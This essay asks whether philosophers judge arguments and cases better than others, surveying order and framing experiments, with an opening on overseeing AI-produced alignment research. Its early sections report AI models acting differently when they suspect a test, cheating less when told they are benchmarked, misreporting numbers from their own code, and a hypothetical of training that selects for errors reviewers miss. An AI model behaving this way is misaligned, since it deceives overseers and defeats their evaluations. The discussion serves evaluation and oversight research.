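# Philosophical expertise and whether AI oversight could select for it

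## What would count as philosophical expertise, and why would AI oversight need it?

Philosophical expertise is skill in dealing with questions that observation and proof leave open, such as what knowledge is, when someone may harm one person to save others, or whether a machine could be conscious. People dispute whether professional philosophers, the apparent experts, have this skill, and over the past two decades philosophers and psychologists have run many experiments that bear on the question. The dispute now also matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably follow the goals people intend for them. AI systems do a growing share of alignment research, and part of what they produce is arguments that somebody has to evaluate.

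Suppose that an AI system, working as a research assistant at an AI company, submits this argument about a new model:

1. In the test scenarios the model had many opportunities to sabotage safety research, and it took none of them.
2. A model that takes none of these opportunities in the tests will take none in real use.
3. Therefore the model is safe to use for safety research.

An employee must now accept the argument, send it back or reject it. The employee is an overseer, someone whose judgment determines whether a company accepts AI-produced research, revises it or uses it for training.

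Premise 1 can be a documented fact. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the British government's AI Security Institute, in simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage by any of the models. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but people who read a sample of those judged every one a false alarm.

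Premise 2 is the difficult one. Souly and colleagues grant that their tests might miss a model with a propensity to sabotage, since it might act only when highly confident of going undetected. The models also sometimes suspected a test. With its reasoning mode on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 36.3 per cent of cases. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 17.1 per cent, yet it was slightly better than Sonnet at telling these tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly, so a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it can't recognise one. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion need not invalidate the test. If the task itself arouses the suspicion, and the model meets the same tasks in real use, then the same suspicion will arise there and the test remains representative. The argument is reasonable, but those conditions are a big assumption,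 and an overseer who accepts premise 2 has to judge whether they hold.

Other results show that a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt to tell the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed (57 to 53). In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. More testing would help the overseer guess which way a score is misleading, but nobody can safely make the decisive observation, which would be to put the model where it could do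 serious harm and see what happens.

### Research that advances by argument

The overseer here is checking conceptual alignment work, which advances mainly by argument because no practical experiment or formal proof can settle it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines conceptual questions as those where people have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this definition, but mathematics and the question of whether some chemical causes cancer do not, however hard they may be. The definition depends on how people can check an answer, not on how much thought it takes to produce one. The theory of relativity was clearly a conceptual achievement, but it falls outside the definition because astronomers could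 test its predictions.

By contrast, some alignment research can be tested. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to do the same, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The comparison used benchmark scores, so nobody needed to follow the agents' reasoning to establish this. Formal proofs are better still in this respect, because a program can check every step.

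Neither kind of check can show whether the benchmark measures the right thing. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) classes the design of benchmarks and metrics with conceptual research, even though it is currently closely tied to running experiments and is often the hardest part. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), benchmarks can quantify common failures, but measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

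Before building a benchmark, its designer has to answer questions such as what should count as deception. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solution with numbers that differed slightly but materially from those in its code. peralice calls this lying. Someone who thinks a lie requires an intention to mislead would first want to know whether the model had one, and whether "intention" is the right word for anything inside it. Someone who cares only about whether the reader is left with false beliefs could call it lying without answering those questions. These two people would build different benchmarks, and running the benchmarks would not show whose definition was better.

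Another example is the question of which decision theory, or rule for choosing among options given one's beliefs and preferences, an AI system should follow. Suppose two copies of one system must each choose, without contact, whether to cooperate with the other or exploit it. They run the same program, so they will almost certainly choose alike. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever act is evidence of the best outcome. Here that is cooperating, because it indicates that the other copy is cooperating too. Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes, so it recommends exploiting, which gets a system more whatever the other copy does. An experiment could confirm that pairs of cooperators end up with more, but this wouldn't settle the dispute, because defenders of causal decision theory already accept that result and deny that it makes cooperation the rational choice.

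The question of what a test on a weak model shows about a strong one is slightly different, because we may eventually find out the answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that researchers can currently test their alignment methods reliably only on models below human level. Misbehaviour in such models is often easy to catch, since they tend to write out what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. Somebody has to judge in advance whether a method that works on them will also work on a model that does neither, and a mistake may come to light only after a company has released the stronger model.

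### The method of cases and experimental philosophy

Philosophers have long approached questions like the one about deception with the method of cases, in which they test an account of a concept against their verdicts on carefully described situations. Suppose someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. The belief is true and the person has decent grounds for it, yet most people hesitate to call it knowledge. If they are right to hesitate, knowledge is more than justified true belief. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in epistemology. Trolley cases, in which saving several people from a runaway trolley means that one other person dies, are used similarly in ethics. Verdicts on such cases are called case judgments, and the method is only as reliable as they are.

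Experimental philosophy uses empirical methods for philosophical purposes. Much of it examines judgments about cases, though some does not, such as Eric Schwitzgebel's finding that books on ethics go missing from academic libraries more often than other philosophy books. Studies of case judgments usually use questionnaires about short stories modelled on philosophers' thought experiments. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) describes an early example, in which Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that people tended to say that a thief in a fully deterministic universe still steals a necklace of their own free will. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe then found that people tend to treat determinism as compatible with moral responsibility when given a concrete story about one person's act, but tend to say the opposite when given an abstract description. Sytsma and colleagues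 count this as a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by the wording rather than the facts of the case. Most of the early experiments tested people without philosophical training, which left room for the expertise defence, the reply that such results do not count against philosophers because philosophers are trained experts.

### Three abilities under one name

People who credit philosophers with expertise may mean any of three abilities. The first is judging cases, which means giving correct verdicts on described situations without being swayed by how they are worded or ordered. The second is rating arguments, which means saying how well an argument or critique succeeds, whatever one thinks of its conclusion. The third is reaching the right position on the disputed question. The overseer in the example might need all three to decide whether a borderline transcript counts as sabotage,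 whether premise 2 survives an objection, and whether the model is in fact safe.

Someone could have one of these abilities and lack the others. A sensible person with no training may see that the reader of the stopped clock does not know the time, yet be unable to answer a clever argument that turns on an ambiguous word. Egler and Ross (2018) note in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* that Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2010, between skill at critically assessing arguments and skill at conducting thought experiments. Egler and Ross also doubt that judging cases is a single ability. Judgments about knowledge seem to draw on the capacity people use to understand one another's minds, while judgments about pushing someone in front of a trolley seem to draw on an emotional reaction. Different processes are open to different biases, so a philosopher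 might be reliable on one kind of case and no better than anyone else on the other.

Someone can also rate an argument well without knowing the right answer to the question it addresses. Cooper and colleagues give the example of an objection to utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The objection is that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, but a believer and a sceptic can agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant against someone who has proposed the theory only for finite cases. Cooper and colleagues conclude that arguments are easier to evaluate than bottom-line answers, especially with the surrounding debate in view. They add that few big philosophical debates have been settled, while both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important.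 This gives their conclusion some support, though two people can agree that an argument is important and disagree entirely about whether it works.

An overseer could judge every argument correctly and still go wrong when combining them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If, for illustration, each paper on its own doubles the odds that the model is safe, ten independent papers multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten rest on the same unproved assumption about how models work, the true multiplier may be little more than two. An overseer who treated those papers as independent would be far too confident, even after rating each one correctly.

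A correct final answer is poor evidence of the other two abilities. When a question has two possible answers, the camp that is right includes people who picked up the view from a teacher and never examined it.

### What selection would require

An AI company cannot yet avoid the problem by leaving people out of oversight. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to assemble more and more of the safety assessments themselves, while humans review the results much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. Some oversight proposals would break a large judgment into small ones, but a person may still have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the safety of the next model, and experts are likely to disagree on such questions. Bowkis and colleagues say that carefully selecting and training judges could help, though they think it is unlikely to be enough. Selection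 can help only if four conditions hold.

Philosophical expertise requires that some people judge arguments better than others, not just more confidently or in better prose, and that they do so consistently. If a hundred equally good judges rate the same arguments, one will score highest by luck, and a company would gain nothing by hiring that person.

A philosopher's advantage must extend to the questions that AI oversight raises. Egler and Ross suspect that philosophical skills are specific, that only some philosophers have them, and that they work only in a narrow range of contexts. If so, twenty years of studying the concept of knowledge may be of little help in deciding what a test on a weak model shows about a strong one.

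The managers or officials who appoint overseers will often lack this ability themselves, so people without it must be able to detect it. In most fields they could score a candidate against an answer key of independently known correct answers, but conceptual questions by definition do not come with one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a closely related worry about the outside evaluators who inspect AI companies. If they report only an overall verdict, it is very hard for anyone to tell whether they did the job well. Cotra wants them to publish their evidence and methods so that other scientists can form their own view. That seems right, but it relies on readers who can judge the evidence, which an appointing manager may not be able to do.

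The advantage must also extend to AI-written material. A reviewer might catch nine out of ten errors in papers by human colleagues. If a company trains an AI system on this reviewer's approval, the training rewards whatever the reviewer lets through, so the remaining errors will disproportionately be of the kind the reviewer misses. The reviewer's record on human papers is then weak evidence of how well they will catch the system's errors. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that do not look like human ones. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test know that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer who relies on knowing where human researchers usually make mistakes has no particular reason to look at the file name.

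## Are philosophers' judgments about cases less biased than other people's?

Researchers test judgments about trolley cases by changing something that should make no difference, such as the order in which people read two cases, and seeing whether the verdicts change. They use this method because there are no agreed correct answers to mark the verdicts against. If philosophical training makes people better at judging cases, philosophers' verdicts should change less than other people's.

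### Order effects

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran the pioneering experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave a series of short moral scenarios to hundreds of people with graduate degrees in philosophy, to academics from other fields and to people outside academia. Everyone rated how good or bad each act was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers varied the order of the scenarios.

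The best-known pair of scenarios comes from the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, the bystander saves the five by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path, which kills him. Most people think pushing the man is wrong whichever scenario they read first, but their judgment of Switch depends more on the order. People who read Switch first tend to accept it and still condemn Push, while people who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly, in line with their judgment of Push. More people therefore rate the two acts equally when Push comes first.

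Two other pairs contrast doing harm with failing to prevent it. In one, someone either snatches a drowning person's life vest or fails to offer one. In the other, someone either takes a person's oxygen or fails to give any. The table shows the percentage of each group that rated the two acts in a pair equally. The trolley figures come from Schwitzgebel (2011), and the others come from a table in Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014).

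| Group | Trolley: Switch first / Push first | Life vest: act first / omission first | Oxygen: act first / omission first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53 / 68 | 44 / 33 | 21 / 37 |
| Academics in other fields | 55 / 71 | 42 / 23 | 18 / 34 |
| Philosophers | 54 / 73 | 38 / 25 | 17 / 29 |
| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50 / 75 | 38 / 17 | 20 / 29 |

The last row covers only 91 ethicists. Order moved their trolley ratings by 25 points, compared with 15 for people outside academia, but with so few ethicists the difference could easily be chance. Philosophers did slightly better than the other groups on the oxygen pair, but over all the scenarios together their order effects were if anything a little larger. The effects were smallest for moral luck, where two people behave identically and chance makes one outcome worse, as when one drunk driver hits a tree and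 another hits a girl. Order shifted the two moral luck pairs by 8 and 4 points in the whole sample.

The last part of the questionnaire was about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. This is the orthodox explanation of why someone might flip the switch but not push the man. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. When the order of a moral luck pair worked in the same direction as the trolley order, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. For the ethics PhDs they were 62 and 29 per cent. Other people's answers did not depend on the order like this, perhaps because they saw no connection between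 the abstract question and the stories.

Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophers' skill consists largely in choosing principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons. This is a little harsh, because a philosopher who revises a principle to fit her verdicts is using the method of cases correctly. But if the order in which she read the cases produced those verdicts, her principle will depend on that order too.

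### What an order effect proves

An order effect sets a minimum on how often people are wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose that a share p of a group accepts some claim, such as that Switch and Push are morally equal, after reading the cases in one order, and a share q of a similar group accepts it after reading them in the other. Suppose also that the claim is either true or false, and that the reading order doesn't affect which.

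The two error rates are 1 − p and 1 − q if the claim is true, and p and q if it is false. Either way, they differ by |p − q|. An error rate cannot be negative, so the higher of the two must be at least |p − q| and their average at least |p − q|/2.

A 20-point gap therefore implies an average error rate of at least 10 per cent, which is the rate if everybody is right in one order and 20 per cent are wrong in the other. The real rate may be much higher. If 60 per cent accept the claim in one order and 40 per cent in the other, the average error rate is 50 per cent whether the claim is true or false.

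Of the philosophers who read Switch and Push, 54 per cent judged the two acts equal in one order and 73 per cent in the other. This gap implies an average error rate of at least 9.5 per cent, but the actual rate must have been higher. If the acts are equal, 46 per cent of philosophers were wrong in one order and 27 per cent in the other, an average of 36.5 per cent. If they are not equal, the average was 63.5 per cent. Most of this error comes from disagreement between philosophers who read the cases in the same order, and it would remain if order had no effect. The order effect alone shows only that philosophers' verdicts on this pair are not close to perfectly reliable.

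### Reflection, familiarity and claimed expertise

One could object that the respondents had answered too quickly, or that only some of them were experts on these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested both possibilities in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects, avoiding the departments they had contacted for the first study.

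Half of the respondents, chosen at random, had to wait at least 15 seconds between reading a scenario and answering. Their instructions were to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. An expert who followed these instructions after reading Switch would probably have thought of Push before it appeared.

The order effect appeared again. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a fairly large shift (d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). Ratings of Push moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Respondents were more likely to rate the two acts equally when Push came first (45 per cent) than when Switch did (24 per cent). In a variant of Push, the bystander uses a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor instead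 of using his hands. People rated this less bad, but the order effect was about as large.

Philosophers showed roughly the same order effects as the comparison group. The sample was large enough that the researchers would very likely have detected even a small difference, and the closest result was a non-significant trend towards smaller effects in philosophers' equality ratings (p = 0.08). Reflection did not reduce the effects either. The people with the delay took about twice as long on the first trolley scenario (a median of 98 seconds, against 49), and fewer of them rated the two acts equally (39 per cent, against 54 per cent). They were evidently thinking about the question, but the order still affected their answers just as much.

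The researchers then looked for a subgroup of philosophers with more stable judgments. Seventy-seven per cent knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. None of these groups had more stable judgments than the rest. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two acts equally was 26 per cent when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Among all the other philosophers, the shares were 42 and 52 per cent. The comparison includes only 99 specialists and the difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that specialists are worse, but it does make it hard to believe that they are much better.

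One result from 2012 failed to replicate. In the original study, the share of philosophers endorsing the doctrine of double effect swung between 70 and 28 per cent depending on whether they read Switch first or second. This time 59 per cent endorsed it after reading Switch first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. The new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took it under conditions close to the original and had not heard of the earlier research. They also showed almost no difference, but the group is too small to rule out an effect as big as the first one. The 2012 swing remains the most dramatic result in this literature, but its support is now rather weak.

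### Saved or killed

The 2015 study also included the "Asian disease" problem, a classic from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Other respondents read about the same two programmes with the numbers given as deaths. Some respondents instead read about a nuclear accident with the same structure, and the researchers pooled the results.

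The share of philosophers who chose the gamble rose from 32 per cent when the wording was about people saved to 79 per cent when it was about people dying. In the comparison group, it rose from 43 to 83 per cent. The philosophers' shift of 47 points is more than twice the trolley effect of 2012, and philosophers who knew about this kind of bias showed it too.

The error bound is harder to apply here. A quarter of 800 is 200, so the two programmes save the same number of people on average, and a philosopher could reasonably hold that either choice is acceptable. If so, neither choice was a mistake, although it is still odd for the wording to decide between them. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the answers might also be rational for another reason. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which makes the certain option better than the stated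 number implies, and they may take "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people would then read the second scenario the same way, yet the wording had much less influence there. They also think that experts would know the numbers are exact.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested a wider range of framings in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022). They gave expert ethicists and laypeople five moral scenarios in a preregistered experiment, whose plans they recorded before collecting the data. They randomly assigned each person wordings expected to either raise or lower agreement with a moral claim. In the first scenario, a shark is approaching five swimmers. Carl can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman swimming in between. Some participants read that the noises would result in the swimmers being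 saved, and others that they would result in the fisherman being killed.

Another scenario adapted the disease problem, which the researchers call prospect framing. The remaining three were based on mental accounting (treating equal gains or losses differently depending on how one categorizes them), the decoy effect (adding an inferior option makes one of the original options more attractive) and actor-observer bias (judging one's own act differently from the same act by someone else).

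Overall, the wordings shifted the judgments of both groups, and the shift was larger in laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not significant. In the individual scenarios, Horvath and Wiegmann found that only prospect framing had a significant effect on philosophers, while laypeople also responded to the saved-or-killed wording in the shark case. Neither group showed an actor-observer effect.

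An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is about equally strong in both, so comparing the groups directly is more informative. The blog Ethical Psychology (2021) quotes the paper's conclusion that philosophers were less biased than laypeople in the shark case and in prospect framing, with no significant difference in the other three scenarios. Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for multiple comparisons. When a reader asked about this, they said the prospect result would remain significant after a correction but the shark result would not.

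The two largest studies reached different results. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that prospect framing influenced philosophers at least as much as people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Horvath and Wiegmann later found that it influenced philosophers less than laypeople. The different comparison groups might explain this. If higher education of any kind protects people a little against framing, philosophers would be less affected than laypeople but no less affected than other people with graduate degrees. Both studies found that prospect framing affects philosophers, which makes it one of the best-supported effects in this field. The order effect on Switch has also appeared in two separate samples of philosophers, though the same two researchers collected both.

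Horvath and Wiegmann also cite work on irrelevant options that they published with Meyer in 2020. If flipping a switch is better than doing nothing, it should still be better when the bystander is given a third option. They report that adding such options affects moral philosophers' judgments too.

### Effects that have not held up

The actor-observer result has a longer history. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a captain about to have twenty captives shot offers a visitor the "privilege" of killing one, in which case the rest will go free. The researchers asked 62 philosophers at a conference and 40 undergraduates whether the visitor has a moral obligation to shoot. The visitor was "you" for some readers and a man called Jim for others.

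Among undergraduates, 19 per cent saw an obligation for themselves and 53 per cent saw one for Jim. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36 per cent seeing an obligation for themselves and 9 per cent for Jim. A second experiment asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible to flip the switch in a trolley case. When they were the bystander, 89 per cent said yes, compared with 64 per cent when the bystander was someone called John. In an earlier study, undergraduates had again differed in the opposite direction, with 65 per cent saying yes for themselves and 90 per cent for someone else.

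These effects are large, but only about 25 or 30 philosophers read each version, and effects in samples that small are often exaggerated or spurious. Tobia and Stich reported a successful replication with Gretchen Chapman. But a later study by Horvath and Wiegmann, which had a much better chance of detecting an effect, found none. They also cite another failed replication, and think there is probably no effect in either group.

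Tobia, Chapman and Stich also reported that the clean smell of Lysol disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. Psychologists once reported many similar priming effects, in which a dirty desk or a hot coffee supposedly altered people's moral judgments. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog argues for separating framing effects from priming effects, on the grounds that the priming effects were not real. If that is right, the Lysol result deserves little weight without independent replication.

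Framing effects on moral judgment have held up better in the general population, though they too have shrunk. McDonald and co-authors (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect size of d = 0.50. This fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

Personality is a different kind of influence, since researchers can measure it but cannot assign it to people. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found in 2011 that extraversion predicts whether philosophers are compatibilists about free will, that is, whether they think people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. Whether compatibilism is true presumably does not depend on how outgoing a philosopher is, so the error bound applies here as well. If 70 per cent of extraverts and 50 per cent of introverts accepted compatibilism (invented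 figures), the average error rate across the two groups would be at least 10 per cent. But despite a correlation with personality, each philosopher could still give the same answer on every occasion. One temperament might also help people see the truth, whereas it is much harder to argue that reading Push before Switch does.

### How many judgments does a frame change?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to justify belief without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replies that this depends on how large the effects are. On her measure, if 90 per cent of people approve of an act under one wording and 20 per cent under another, 70 people in every hundred would have answered differently under the other wording, and nobody should trust their own verdict. She collected the studies of moral judgment that reported suitable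 percentages, including the 2012 study of philosophers, and found that the significant effects were much smaller, ranging from 4 to 40 points with an average of about 20.

By this estimate, about 80 per cent of judgments would have been the same under the other frame. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45 per cent chance of error is too high for justified belief, and 20 per cent is well below that. Demaree-Cotton adds that the experiments mostly use strange and difficult dilemmas. People with strong views about an everyday question should be harder to sway, and some evidence from research on framing outside morality supports this.

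Her central point is right, and it counts against the more alarming interpretations of these experiments. However, a verdict could survive a change of frame and still be wrong, so an 80 per cent chance of surviving is not an 80 per cent chance of being correct. Someone whose verdict flips with the frame is right under one of the two frames, so a 20 per cent flip rate contributes only 10 percentage points to the average error rate, the same figure as the bound gives. Any errors among the 80 per cent of verdicts that don't flip would add to that.

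Demaree-Cotton's measure, the gap between two percentages, can also understate the influence of framing, because people who change their answers in opposite directions cancel out. The actor-observer experiments illustrate this, whether or not the effect is real. In the trolley case, "yes" answers went from 65 to 90 per cent among undergraduates when the wording changed from "you" to "John", and from 89 to 64 per cent among philosophers. In a sample with equal numbers of both, 77 per cent would have said yes under each wording. The measure would put the influence of the frame at zero, although a quarter of the people in each group had changed their answer. An average gap of 20 points therefore means that at least 20 per cent of judgments depend on the frame.

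She also left out studies that ask people to choose a course of action instead of judging it morally, which excludes the ordinary disease problem. Its effect on philosophers in 2015 was more than double her average. The exclusion now looks less justified than in 2014, because Horvath and Wiegmann asked people how far they agreed with a moral claim, and prospect framing still had the biggest effect of the five.

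Small effects can also add up. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that several frames may act on one judgment at once, and that nobody had studied how they combine. Schwitzgebel (2015) makes a similar point about arguments that rest on several judgments. If an argument needs three judgments, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being stable, the chance that all three are stable is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

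A 20-point gap could also mean either that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are swayed every time and the rest never are. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between, but these experiments cannot settle the question because they compare groups rather than follow individuals. The answer matters for selecting good judges, since looking for steady people would have little point if everyone wavered equally.

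### Did the experiments test expertise?

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that philosophers and laypeople were doing different tasks in the early experiments. A layperson who reads about a trolley has to form a verdict on the spot, while a moral philosopher who has taught the case for years should remember what she thinks. The order of two scenarios in a questionnaire cannot change what she concluded a decade ago. On Schwitzgebel's blog, Rini gives the example of Peter Singer, who has argued for over forty years that letting distant people die of poverty is like letting a child drown in front of you. If someone at a conference asked Singer whether the two are alike, it would be very strange for him to ask for a moment to work it out.

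Rini's argument does not assume that philosophers' verdicts are any good. A philosopher with a bad but settled view should also repeat it. The order effects are therefore puzzling, and Rini considers four explanations:

1. Some of the respondents were not really experts.
2. They answered without paying attention.
3. They had never formed an opinion about these cases, and the questionnaire forced them to give one.
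4. They had formed opinions, but their opinions change from one occasion to the next.

Rini argues that philosophers' opinions would threaten the claim that they are experts only if the opinions were unstable and philosophers were unaware of it. Someone who knows that she goes back and forth about Switch will not base a theory on her judgment about it. There is some evidence that people know which of their judgments are unstable. In a 2010 study of non-philosophers by Jennifer Cole Wright, the judgments people were confident about were less prone to order effects.

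Wesley Buckwalter, one of the researchers behind the actor-observer experiments, objects in *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* that Rini gives no evidence for three empirical assumptions: that philosophers knew the scenarios, that they answered from memory, and that memory is immune to order effects. Many of the scenarios in the 2012 study were new. In one, a lazy construction worker throws bags of concrete off a roof and kills a passer-by. In another, a firefighter can save five children only by smashing a window and knocking a toddler off a platform outside. Philosophers may recognise the structure of the firefighter case, but they cannot remember a verdict on it if they have never read it before.

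Buckwalter is right about Ralph but less convincing on the firefighter, because a philosopher with settled views about means and side effects could apply them to a new story without much thought. His third point is stronger than it may look, since people's memories of their past opinions might well shift to fit what they have just said.

Schwitzgebel responds to each of Rini's explanations. He sees no particular reason to suspect impostors, because he and Cushman recruited philosophers mainly by asking heads of department to forward an email, and most of the replies came within days. The median respondent spent 40 seconds on the first scenario and 34 on the second, which is enough for a thoughtful answer to a short story. He takes the other two explanations more seriously. The 2015 study was a response to an early version of Rini's paper, which is why it included the questions about familiarity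 and stable opinions. Philosophers who claimed a stable opinion were no less subject to order effects, and Schwitzgebel infers that they mostly do not know how stable their opinions are.

Rini answers that the question about stability was a poor one. Philosophers may not like to describe their professional opinions as unstable, so some of those who claimed stability may have known that theirs were unstable. This is probably partly right, but the pressure to claim stability cannot have been very strong, because nearly half of the philosophers who were asked did not claim it. The researchers put the question only to people who knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. These were 77 per cent of the philosophers, and 40 per cent of all the philosophers claimed a stable opinion.

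Rini would prefer to question the same philosophers twice, some time apart, let them say they have no settled view, and focus on those who rely on a particular verdict in their work and believe it is reliable. This would be a better test than any of the experiments so far because it would measure instability in individuals directly, whereas the existing studies infer it from differences between groups.

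Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raised a separate objection, that people might learn something from the first scenario that rightly affects their judgment of the second. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask their question after participants have read all the scenarios. Schwitzgebel doubts that professional philosophers learned anything important about trolley cases from a brief questionnaire. He also points out that the question about the doctrine of double effect came at the end. This second reply is much weaker now, because he and Cushman failed in 2015 to replicate the effect on answers to that question. The first still seems sound for ethicists who have known both cases for years.

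A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog objected, more practically, that philosophers rarely judge several cases in quick succession without any surrounding discussion, so the instability may seldom matter in their work. Schwitzgebel grants that the setting is artificial. He also expects that Frances Kamm, who has written a great deal about trolley cases, would judge them the same way in any order. But he thinks that whether a philosophical argument succeeds depends less on the few people who publish about a problem than on the many more trained readers who decide whether to accept their arguments. The philosophers in his experiments were readers of this kind.

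## Does the expertise defence survive the experiments?

The expertise defence became popular around 2010, when, according to Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, most of the experiments had used American undergraduates. Defenders replied that nobody would test a theory in physics by asking people who had never studied the subject. Kirk Ludwig compared philosophers with mathematicians, Steven Hales compared them with physicists, and Timothy Williamson compared them with lawyers. Their versions differ in detail, but the shared argument is roughly this:

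1. Trained mathematicians, physicists and lawyers judge questions in their own field better than untrained people do, so the mistakes of untrained people are no evidence against them.
2. Philosophy is a discipline of the same sort, and its training includes years of practice in applying general concepts to particular cases.
3. Unless someone shows otherwise, we should therefore presume that philosophers judge philosophical cases better than untrained people do.
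4. The experiments that found bias in case judgments tested untrained people.
5. These experiments therefore give philosophers no reason to distrust their own case judgments.

Premise 4 was largely true in 2010 but is false now, because researchers have since found order and framing effects in hundreds of philosophers. The presumption in step 3 decides who has to produce evidence. Williamson puts the burden on the critics, since we do not normally doubt the professional skill of a whole discipline without a specific reason. He also claims only modest expertise for philosophers, asking who ever said that their advantage over undergraduates was as dramatic as a chess grandmaster's over a beginner.

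Even if Williamson is right about the burden of proof, this only helps philosophers who want to carry on as before. A company that appoints philosophers as overseers because they are philosophers is assuming that they have an advantage. It needs positive evidence for that assumption, which an unrefuted presumption doesn't provide.

### Practice without feedback

In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander (2010) reject the comparison in premise 2. Years of practice make people better at chess, mathematics, physics and weather forecasting, but seem to do little for clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, polygraph examiners or stockbrokers. The main difference is feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, while a philosopher who judges that it is wrong to push a man in front of the trolley never finds out whether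 she was right.

Expertise also tends to be narrow. Chess masters have no particular advantage at poker, and philosophers who are skilled with texts and arguments may not be skilled at judging cases. Gonnerman and colleagues consider whether better-organised concepts, knowledge of theories or practice with hypotheticals might protect philosophers from bias, and find no good reason to think so.

Biases are especially hard to unlearn without feedback. As Horvath points out, hardly anyone told philosophers that irrelevant factors were influencing their verdicts until experimental philosophers did, and introspection does not reveal this influence. People are also reluctant to accept that they are biased, even when someone tells them.

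Philosophy students get plenty of feedback from teachers, examiners and later referees, but it mostly shows whether other philosophers agree with them. Students will therefore learn their teachers' mistakes as efficiently as their correct verdicts. Training could still greatly change how philosophers judge cases without independent feedback, but the usual reason for expecting those changes to be improvements would be missing.

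Another reply is to give up the comparison with other fields. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, doesn't dispute the philosopher Jesper Ryberg's account of how expertise works in mathematics and chess, but suggests that moral expertise may be of another type. This is possible, but the comparison was the main reason for presuming that philosophers had expertise. Without it, defenders need other evidence that this other type of expertise exists.

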